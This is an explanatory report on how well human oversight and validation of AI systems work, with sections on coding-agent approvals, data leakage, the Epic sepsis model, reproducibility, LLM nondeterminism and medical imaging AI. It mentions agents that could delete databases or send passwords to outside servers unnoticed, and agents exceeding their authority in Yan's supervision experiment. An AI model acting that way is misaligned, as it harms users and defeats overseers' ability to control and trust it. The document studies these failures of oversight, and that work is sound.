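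Three quarters of respondents checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This would be a sensible way to divide limited attention if people kept to it, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands that should have stood out.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically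 significant.

Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the finished code. An agent can delete a database or send a password to an outside server and still deliver a program that works. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have trouble finding out about such actions afterwards.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven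 types of action.

The respondents were volunteers who described their own habits, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the percentages could be quite different among developers in general. Still, the respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness, and their answers are consistent with the company's records.

### Green's case against oversight policies

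In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and found two flaws. He argued that governments should stop relying on human overseers as their main protection against bad algorithms.

The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. An overseer is supposed to recognise when the algorithm is wrong and correct it without spoiling the decisions it gets right. According to Green, the evidence shows that people defer to the algorithm when they should not, and often make the decision worse when they override it.

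The second flaw follows from the first. If a government agency may use a doubtful algorithm only if an official reviews its output, and the official cannot review it effectively, the requirement removes none of the harm but makes the algorithm look acceptable. The agency and the vendor can point to the official as the safeguard, and blame the official for not intervening when something goes wrong. Green therefore thinks that such policies legitimize flawed systems and create a false sense of security.

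Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence and decide whether the agency may go ahead. This would move the burden of proof to the agency, whereas under most existing policies critics have to show that oversight has failed, usually after people have been harmed.

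Later experiments largely support his first claim. The Joint Research Centre's decision-makers did not correct the generic AI's bias, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Neither experiment tested his second claim, about legitimacy. Testing it would require finding out whether agencies adopt worse algorithms when they can promise that a person will review the output.

The claim about legitimacy applies to one part of the EU guidelines. Under the expert group's rule on oversight and testing, a developer can argue for less testing by adding a reviewer, and nobody has to measure how good the reviewer is. If the firm in the loan example tested its software less because it had loan officers, both the officers' review and the reduced testing would leave applicants worse off.

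Anthropic's change to Claude Code resembles the first stage of Green's proposal. The company tested whether approval by users worked, found that it mostly did not, and replaced it. But users had relied on permission requests long before that experiment. The company also decided for itself what to measure and what to conclude, which Green's second stage, public review, is meant to prevent.

### Whether better conditions improve oversight

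The main reply to Green is that people oversee algorithms badly because of their working conditions. Organisations give them little time, poor information, no feedback, and hundreds of routine requests for each dangerous one. If this is right, governments should improve these conditions rather than give up on human overseers. Recent work on interfaces gives this reply some support.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had important consequences. The researchers then designed an interface that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. They also became more confident, which could lead them to stop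 checking too soon.

A more radical change is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had been unsure, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing participants the model's two best answers made them much more accurate where the model was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy where it was wrong, which is where a human reviewer is needed. When participants instead solved parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers, the researchers did not find the same sign of over-reliance.

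A bank could use this approach by asking the officer to judge an applicant's income and debts before it shows her the score, but she would then have to do much of the work the software was supposed to save. This might be worthwhile for a mortgage, but a developer cannot work through every command this way.

Designers can also give people more time to think, which may help them notice mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses measures such as an extra click or a disclaimer at important moments, and "cognitive forcing functions", which make users reason for themselves before they accept an answer. Anthropic's results suggest that designers should use these measures sparingly, because permission requests are also meant to make people stop and think, and their effect wore off within a session.

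Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules beforehand, when they were not in the middle of a task. The rules blocked fewer cases in which the agent exceeded its authority than either alternative did. The people who wrote rules had mostly told the agent to ask them, and they usually said yes when it did.

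The material people review may matter more than the time they have to review it. Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than single commands, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of an agent's changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. But these developers may have been more careful to begin with, which a survey cannot rule out.

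Explanations have been less helpful than the transparency requirement might suggest. The Joint Research Centre's deciders could see how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade, but they still did not resist the biased advice. In an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

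Interface design also cannot fix every problem with oversight work. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and distinguished the aspects of the work that an interface can support from those it cannot. In Wu's survey, 63% of developers found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, although most also said agents had reduced their workload. An organisation that wants good oversight may have to give each person fewer cases to review, which costs money.

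These findings weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they strengthen his argument for testing first, because nobody can tell from an interface alone what effect it will have. A design that seems sensible can make people faster without making them more accurate, or have no effect where the AI is wrong.

Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides correcting errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, also connects oversight with accountability and empathy. A rejected applicant may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person who can be held responsible for the decision. This is a good reason to keep an officer involved, but not to test the software less before release, since the officer's sympathy does not make the score more accurate.

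Green's proposal is also difficult to put into practice, because proving that oversight works requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is easy for planted errors, such as a deliberately altered loan file, but much harder for discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that a provider and the organisation using its system may interpret fairness differently, so there may be no agreed correct outcome to compare an overseer's decision with. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias. A bank that wanted to test whether its officers also catch unfair refusals would first have to write down what it considers unfair. It could then plant such refusals among the files.

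## Validation and reproducibility: data leakage and a hospital sepsis model

Whether human review helps depends on how often the software is wrong. Developers usually estimate this error rate on test data kept back from training. Data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training, makes the estimate too low.

Suppose the loan firm tests its model on 1,000 past applications, but 200 of them are copies of training records because the bank once merged two databases. The model gets all 200 copies right and 560 (70%) of the 800 new applications, so it scores 76%. In use, every application is new, so its accuracy is 70%, and the bank will see 30 errors per hundred decisions instead of the 24 it expects.

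In general, if a share *d* of the test records are copies that the model gets right, and its real accuracy is *a*, leakage inflates the score by *d* × (1 − *a*). Here that is 0.2 × 0.3, or six percentage points. A competing model with a real accuracy of 74%, tested without leakage, would score lower than this one.

A developer can find exact copies with a short script, probably in under an hour. Near-copies, such as one borrower listed under two surnames, take longer to find.

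### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted how often such errors had reached the scientific literature. A systematic search was impractical because different fields use different names for the errors, so they gathered reviews in which scientists had already documented errors in their own fields. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, all of which reported leakage and which together identified 294 affected papers.

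They sort leakage into eight types. The loan examples are invented.

| Type of leakage | How the loan firm could cause it |
|---|---|
| No test set | It measures accuracy on the loans it trained on |
| Shared pre-processing | It fills in missing incomes with an average that includes the test loans |
| Shared feature selection | It picks the ten facts that best predict default in all the data, and only then sets aside a test set |
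| Duplicates | The same loan is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | The model uses the number of reminder letters, which the bank sends only after a missed payment |
| Temporal leakage | It trains on loans from 2024 and tests on loans from 2022 |
| Dependent records | One borrower's first loan is in the training set and her second is in the test set |
| Sampling bias | It leaves borderline applicants out of the test |

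Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include sampling bias, because it also makes a model appear to perform better than it will on the cases the claim covers. Earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage, since no test record reaches the training set. The Dutch heathland model, which had neighbouring patches of land in both the training and test sets, is an example of dependent records.

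In its latest count, from May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of them. Among the reviews that state how many papers they checked, the share with errors ranges from 15% to 100%, so the total is a poor guide to how common leakage is in science as a whole. The total is probably far too low, as AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* argues, because researchers in most fields have never looked for leakage. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code.

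#### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction themselves. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex models were better.

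In one of the four papers, Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. The fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the remaining paper, their advantage over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

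All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and reviewers could not have found the errors by reading them. The errors were found because the researchers had shared their code. Papers whose researchers shared nothing were not among the 12, so nobody knows whether they contain similar errors.

Small test sets also made it hard to tell whether one model was better than another, and nine of the 12 papers did not report whether the difference could be due to chance. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its model scored 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and its advantage over the older models was not statistically significant.

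To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions. The researcher must argue that the test data stayed separate, that every feature is legitimate and that the test set resembles the cases the claim is about. The sheet would have revealed the errors in all four papers, although its designers already knew about them. Princeton University's *REFORMS* is a broader checklist, agreed by 19 researchers, that also covers study design.

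I expect someone who knows the data to need about half a day for the sheet's 21 questions. Nobody can check the answers without the code and data, but the sheet at least requires an argument, while a yes is often enough on the EU assessment list.

### The Epic sepsis model

Product developers can avoid data leakage by testing a model on a small scale in real use, where the outcomes have not happened yet and cannot leak. Scientists often lack this option. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before anyone independent had published such a test.

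Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model reads a patient's record every 15 minutes and updates a risk score between 0 and 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

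Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

#### The 2021 validation

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. They checked its scores from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

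Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, nearly 7,000, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

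Doctors already knew about many of the cases the model caught. In 183 stays, it flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic cited this number in the model's defence because doctors might otherwise have missed these patients, while the researchers cited it as a sign that the model added little, since it was 7% of all sepsis cases. Both readings are fair, and a hospital would have to decide whether finding one such patient justifies about 38 alerts.

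Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers' threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", but doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures.

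A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. Epic's point about openness is stronger, because a hospital with the formula and its own records could have done this validation itself.

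#### Why the developer's figure was higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the gap to its different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

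The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for a single model under three accepted definitions.

Timing mattered even more for Epic's model. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that calculated the model's AUC for different parts of the hospital stay.

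| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

A doctor who orders a blood culture, which tests for infection, already suspects one. Before that point, when a warning would be most useful, the model was barely better than chance. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a similar example of an illegitimate feature, in which a model predicts high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it. Finding this problem required asking what the doctors knew at the time. Checking for duplicates or cleanly separating training and test data would not have revealed it, because the information is in the record when the model makes its prediction.

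Epic could have found this by recalculating its own results using only the scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture. It already had the data, so the check would probably have taken an analyst a few days.

#### Results at other hospitals

Results from one hospital may not be typical, so Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the original sepsis model, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported.

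Epic's figures were also too high for its models of readmission and end-of-life care, but not for its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for that model, compared with 0.80 in Epic's data. A buyer could not have told from Epic's documents which figures would prove accurate.

#### The second version

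Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
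|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time the results agree with Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic seems to have largely fixed the main fault of the first version. In the same study the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so it also performed well at some hospitals.

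The thresholds are the best argument for local validation, because Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan also had to exclude 30% of its sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which the model needs for a reliable score. The AUC of 0.82 does not reflect these patients.

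Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on how its predictions are evaluated. They tested the new version of the sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they used only each patient's highest score, as most researchers do, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true one, when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

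The usual method favors the model. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the last eight hours before onset and so ignores earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, so the model has little time to make a mistake about them. But the method doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, over 12 hours, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Local retraining may account for part of the difference.

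The two teams' results also conflict on how to handle false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time after each alert, which they found greatly reduced the total number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm often silenced the later, correct one. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions should test its silencing rule along with the model.

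None of these studies measured whether the model saves lives. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

#### What a local check costs

A hospital can catch most of these problems by running the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to anyone, and then comparing them with what happened to the patients. The Boston hospitals did this for eleven weeks and collected 1,049 cases of sepsis. A hospital with a tenth of their patients would see only about 100 cases in that time and might need most of a year for a precise result.

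The computing costs almost nothing, since the software produces the scores anyway. The main burdens on the hospital are the analyst's time and the delay. Many hospitals have no such analyst, and the editorial accompanying the 2021 study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can do this work. A hospital without an analyst could share the work with neighbouring hospitals, but it would still need its own threshold.

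### Re-running published notebooks

Validation shows whether a result holds for new patients or borrowers, while reproducibility requires only that repeating the experiment gives the same result. Scientists often share Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, explanatory text and results, and are similar to the replication files in the EU guidelines.

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) found 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 biomedical publications and tried to re-run 15,817 of them automatically. Those 15,817 were all in Python, the most common programming language in the collection.

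| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 15,817 |
| Required software installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only 8.5% of the notebooks whose software installed reproduced their original results. Samuel and Mietchen had run the same test on a smaller collection in 2021 and got 9.1%, so the rate had not improved after two more years of publications.

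About 9,100 notebooks stopped with an error. In 6,588 of them, Python could not find or load a package the code needed, usually because the researchers had not fully recorded what they had installed. Another 1,249 failed because of a missing file, often when the code pointed to a folder on its creator's own computer.

The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are more worrying, because the user gets no error message. Only one of them came with a standard list of required packages, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical results. When a notebook had no list, the test used the current default versions of the packages, which may calculate something slightly differently from the versions the researchers used.

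The test was automatic, and a person could often have repaired a failed notebook by installing one package or correcting a file path, so these figures do not mean that nine in ten of the published findings are wrong. Samuel and Mietchen also did not use the ready-made copies of the original software environment that some researchers had supplied. Still, a company that has to explain a disputed loan decision three years later would face the same problems as someone rerunning these notebooks, and the engineer who knew which package was missing may have left.

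Developers routinely save the exact package versions, which takes one command, and run everything once on a clean computer before release. The notebooks that gave identical results took less than a minute each on average, but a large model can take days to retrain. The loan firm could therefore rerun the full training once per release and a small sample of it after every change.

The civil war papers had complete code and data, but rerunning the code would not have revealed their errors, because anyone who repeats an experiment that contains leakage gets the same inflated score.

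### Why language models give different answers to the same prompt

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often does not.

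Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Language models add up millions of rounded numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the probabilities.

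Rounding would give the same result every time if the numbers were always added in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued in 2025 that the order changes mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in batches. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the starting value for the random choices, does not help because the seed controls only the sampling.

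A tiny difference matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* (msuiche) reports that when Thinking Machines Lab ran 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens.

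Hardware and batch size can change a model's final answer, not just its wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and number of processors. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on a mathematics competition, but only about one point on a larger set of mathematics problems. A three-point improvement reported from one run on a short test may therefore be due only to a change of hardware.

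*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. If the loan firm used a language model, rounding would not change the decision for an applicant whose probability of "approve" was 0.99, but an applicant near 0.5 could get a different answer when the system was busier.

#### The price of identical answers

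Developers can remove this variation with batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that the programs that run language models have begun to include it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for one of these programs, SGLang. In normal operation, 50 trials of one test produced up to 18 different outputs, but in the new mode every test produced only one.

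The new mode was about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. LMSYS recommends the new mode mainly for finding faults and for reproducible experiments. This seems reasonable, since many companies would accept a third more computing time for a test before release, but few would accept it for every customer's question.

Yuan and colleagues offer two alternatives. A developer can calculate with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which nearly eliminated the variation in their experiments but needs more memory and computing. Or the developer can run the test several times with random sampling switched on and report the average and its margin of error, though ten runs take ten times as much computing as one.

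For most products I would choose repeated runs over a deterministic test. A deterministic test always gives the same answer, but that may be one of 80 answers the model would give under slightly different conditions, and a customer could receive any of the others. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary, which is closer to what the expert group means by reliability. The deterministic mode is more useful for tracing a particular fault, because an engineer can change one thing at a time.

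#### When the model itself changes

None of these methods helps if the model has changed. Many companies use a model hosted on its provider's servers and cannot keep a copy. If the provider retires it, nobody can repeat the original experiment, even with the saved prompts and settings, because any later test would run on a different model.

A silent update under the same name is harder to handle because the user may not notice it. Suppose the loan firm uses a hosted model to summarise applicants' letters and finds in March that it omits 2% of the debts they mention. In June the figure is 5%. The applicants may have changed, or the provider may have changed the model, and the firm cannot tell which from the new letters alone.

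The firm could tell if it had kept 200 letters from March and sent them again. A few extra errors could be due to batch effects, so it should send the letters several times on each occasion and compare the averages. It should also request a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and store every prompt and answer with the date and the model's full name. Storing these records and processing 200 short letters a week cost little. The larger expense is paying someone to read the results, and that person needs the authority to stop using the model.

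If a decision has to be repeatable for years, the firm could instead download and keep a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and run the model itself. It would then need its own or rented hardware and someone to maintain it, and might have to accept a less capable model. The firm would also have to archive the software that runs the model. Otherwise the model may eventually fail to start, as happened with the biomedical researchers' notebooks.

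## What makers of medical imaging AI tell the public

Hospitals use AI to look for tumours on mammograms, measure lung nodules and sort chest X-rays by urgency. A company needs a CE mark to sell such software in the EU, so it has to test its product and keep records. Hospitals and patients rarely see those records, so they depend largely on what the company chooses to publish.

EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, from I (lowest) to III. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) explains that a company can certify a class I product itself. A class II product needs an audit by a notified body, an outside organisation that examines the validation results, among other things.

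### Fourteen products and 55 questions

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the public could learn about products in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class. This class includes software that could influence a decision that leads to surgery or seriously harms a patient's health. In January 2023 the researchers took all 14 class IIb products, made by 13 companies, from an independent online list of radiology AI, now called the Health AI Register.

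Their questionnaire began as 78 questions that Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues had tried out on three medical AI tools in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (2022). The questions came from checklists for reporting medical research and from ethics guidelines, including those of the EU expert group. For the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the questions about the algorithm with a single request for a summary. They also added 15 questions from the expert group's assessment list, on subjects such as human oversight, cybersecurity and whether outsiders could audit the product. The final 55 questions covered intended use, development, ethics, validation, and the limits on where and for whom a hospital should use the product.

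Jana Fehr gave 1 point for complete information, 0.5 for partial information and 0 for none. She spent up to ten minutes on each company's website. She also used the online list, the EU's medical device database (EUDAMED), and free-to-read scientific papers with at least one author from the company.

The scores ranged from 6.4% for SenseTime's SenseCare Lung Pro to 60.9% for Vara, a German breast-screening product. The median was 29.1%, or 16 of the 55 points.

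| Information | Products with at least partial information (of 14) |
|---|---|
| What goes into the software and what comes out | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Limits on where or for whom to use it | 7 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance for different demographic groups | 5 |
| Consent of the patients in the training data | 4 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
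| Potential harm from errors | 1 |
| Monitoring for bias | 0 |

The companies stated publicly what their software was for, but seldom whose scans they had used to train it. For seven products, they had published nothing about the training data. This matters because a model can be less accurate for patients who differ from those in its training data. No company had published an analysis of how certain its model's predictions were, although the expert group wants systems to indicate how likely errors are. The companies did better on human oversight, which they mentioned in the documents for 13 products.

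Even the warnings were incomplete. Vara's documents mentioned that the data might underrepresent elderly women, but not that the product was untested outside Germany. The maker of Transpara, another breast-screening product, was more candid and disclosed that its training data contained too many patients from Western populations, which might explain why the product had performed worse in an Asian setting. Only one company, Oxipit, discussed the harm a wrong diagnosis could do, and it considered this harm negligible.

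The ten products with published research all scored at least 22.7%, while the four without any scored at most 11.8%.

The list of gaps is more informative than the exact scores. One person did the scoring, and a cybersecurity certificate could earn as many points as a description of the training patients. Only papers with a company author counted, so an independent hospital's study could not raise a product's score. Fehr and colleagues defend the ten-minute search limit by arguing that few people would search for hours. This is probably true of patients, but a hospital about to buy the software would search for longer.

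### How many products have published evidence

Van Leeuwen and colleagues had asked a simpler question about a larger group of products, namely whether anyone had published a peer-reviewed study of them. In 2020 they found no such study for 64 of 100 CE-marked radiology products. They could not establish the risk class of 15 products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the count for March 2023 in a follow-up with the same main title, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*.

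| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of an effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients' health or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the company | 49% of 237 | 45% of 421 newer papers |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% of 237 | 16% of 421 newer papers |

Much of the improvement came from products that had been on the market longer. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. These figures imply that only about half of the 88 newer products had a paper in 2023.

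One paper is also a weak standard, because most of the research measured only how accurate the software was by itself. Less than a third of the products had evidence of an effect on anything beyond accuracy. In the Copenhagen trial, an accurate tool made no significant difference to how dispatchers performed. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough for software that only takes a measurement the radiologist would otherwise take by hand. This seems right as long as the radiologist uses the measurement in the same way.

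The market has grown since the 2023 count. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* found 222 products in the register in August 2024. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 products for analysing lung nodules that were on sale in January 2025. Six had no peer-reviewed research. Of the 60 studies it found on the other ten, only four tested the software prospectively and none measured the effect on patients' health. A German regulation of 2024 makes computer-assisted detection compulsory in lung cancer screening, so screening centres there have to choose a product despite these gaps in the evidence.

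### What certifiers see

When public documents are missing, a company may still have internal ones. Notified bodies see confidential files, and Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that companies may tell regulators and customers things they do not publish. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers need not publish the evidence they give regulators and may call it commercially sensitive. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices (Medical Device HQ, *MDR Article 32*). The maker of a class IIb product can therefore comply with this law and still score close to zero on the questionnaire.

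The 2022 pilot gives some idea of what companies know but do not publish. Fehr and colleagues asked the developers of three tools to answer the questions themselves, and the tools scored between 59% and 67%. The pilot scored 67 questions, so these results are not strictly comparable with those of 2024. One tool, which detects a type of cancer on X-rays, was already on sale. Its developers had compared its performance across patient groups and found no differences, but they would not disclose the details for business reasons.

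The other two tools were still in validation. One developer had bought part of its training data from a broker, and the other had used a public dataset. Neither knew when the data had been collected, and the second did not know whether the patients had consented, so a certifier could not have found this information in a confidential file either.

In 2020, 32 of the 100 products were in class I, which meant they had no outside certifier. Van Leeuwen and colleagues noticed that similar products could be in different classes. For example, two companies could sell software for detecting blocked arteries in the brain, and only one of them might have had to show its validation results to anyone. The EU has since tightened the rules, and only two of the 16 lung products in the 2026 survey were still in class I.

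Under the EU guidelines, a company could also inform practitioners and end-users through a manual that only its customers receive. A maker with a low score may therefore still meet the transparency requirement, even though the public cannot check its product.

However, documents written for clinicians can also leave out a great deal. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan. None gave a full account of the test patients' age, sex and nationality or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Even that number can be useful. One insert showed that the standalone test of a lung-nodule detector used only 36 cases. European manuals may be more complete, but the Japanese results give hospitals a good reason to read the manual before buying.

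### What a hospital or a patient can check

A hospital can confirm that a product has a CE mark, read any published studies and ask the company for the rest. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists questions that potential users would ask a vendor, such as what data went into the product, how the company validated it and what its limitations are. The hospital may not get answers. When Antonissen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the makers of the 16 lung products, six did not complete it.

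Even a good study may describe an older version of the software. Product names also change, which makes the right study harder to find. Veye Lung Nodules, one of the 14 products in the 2024 study, now appears as DeepHealth Lung. DeepHealth acquired the product's maker, Aidence, in 2022, according to *Radiologie-AI anno 2025* (van Leeuwen, 2025).

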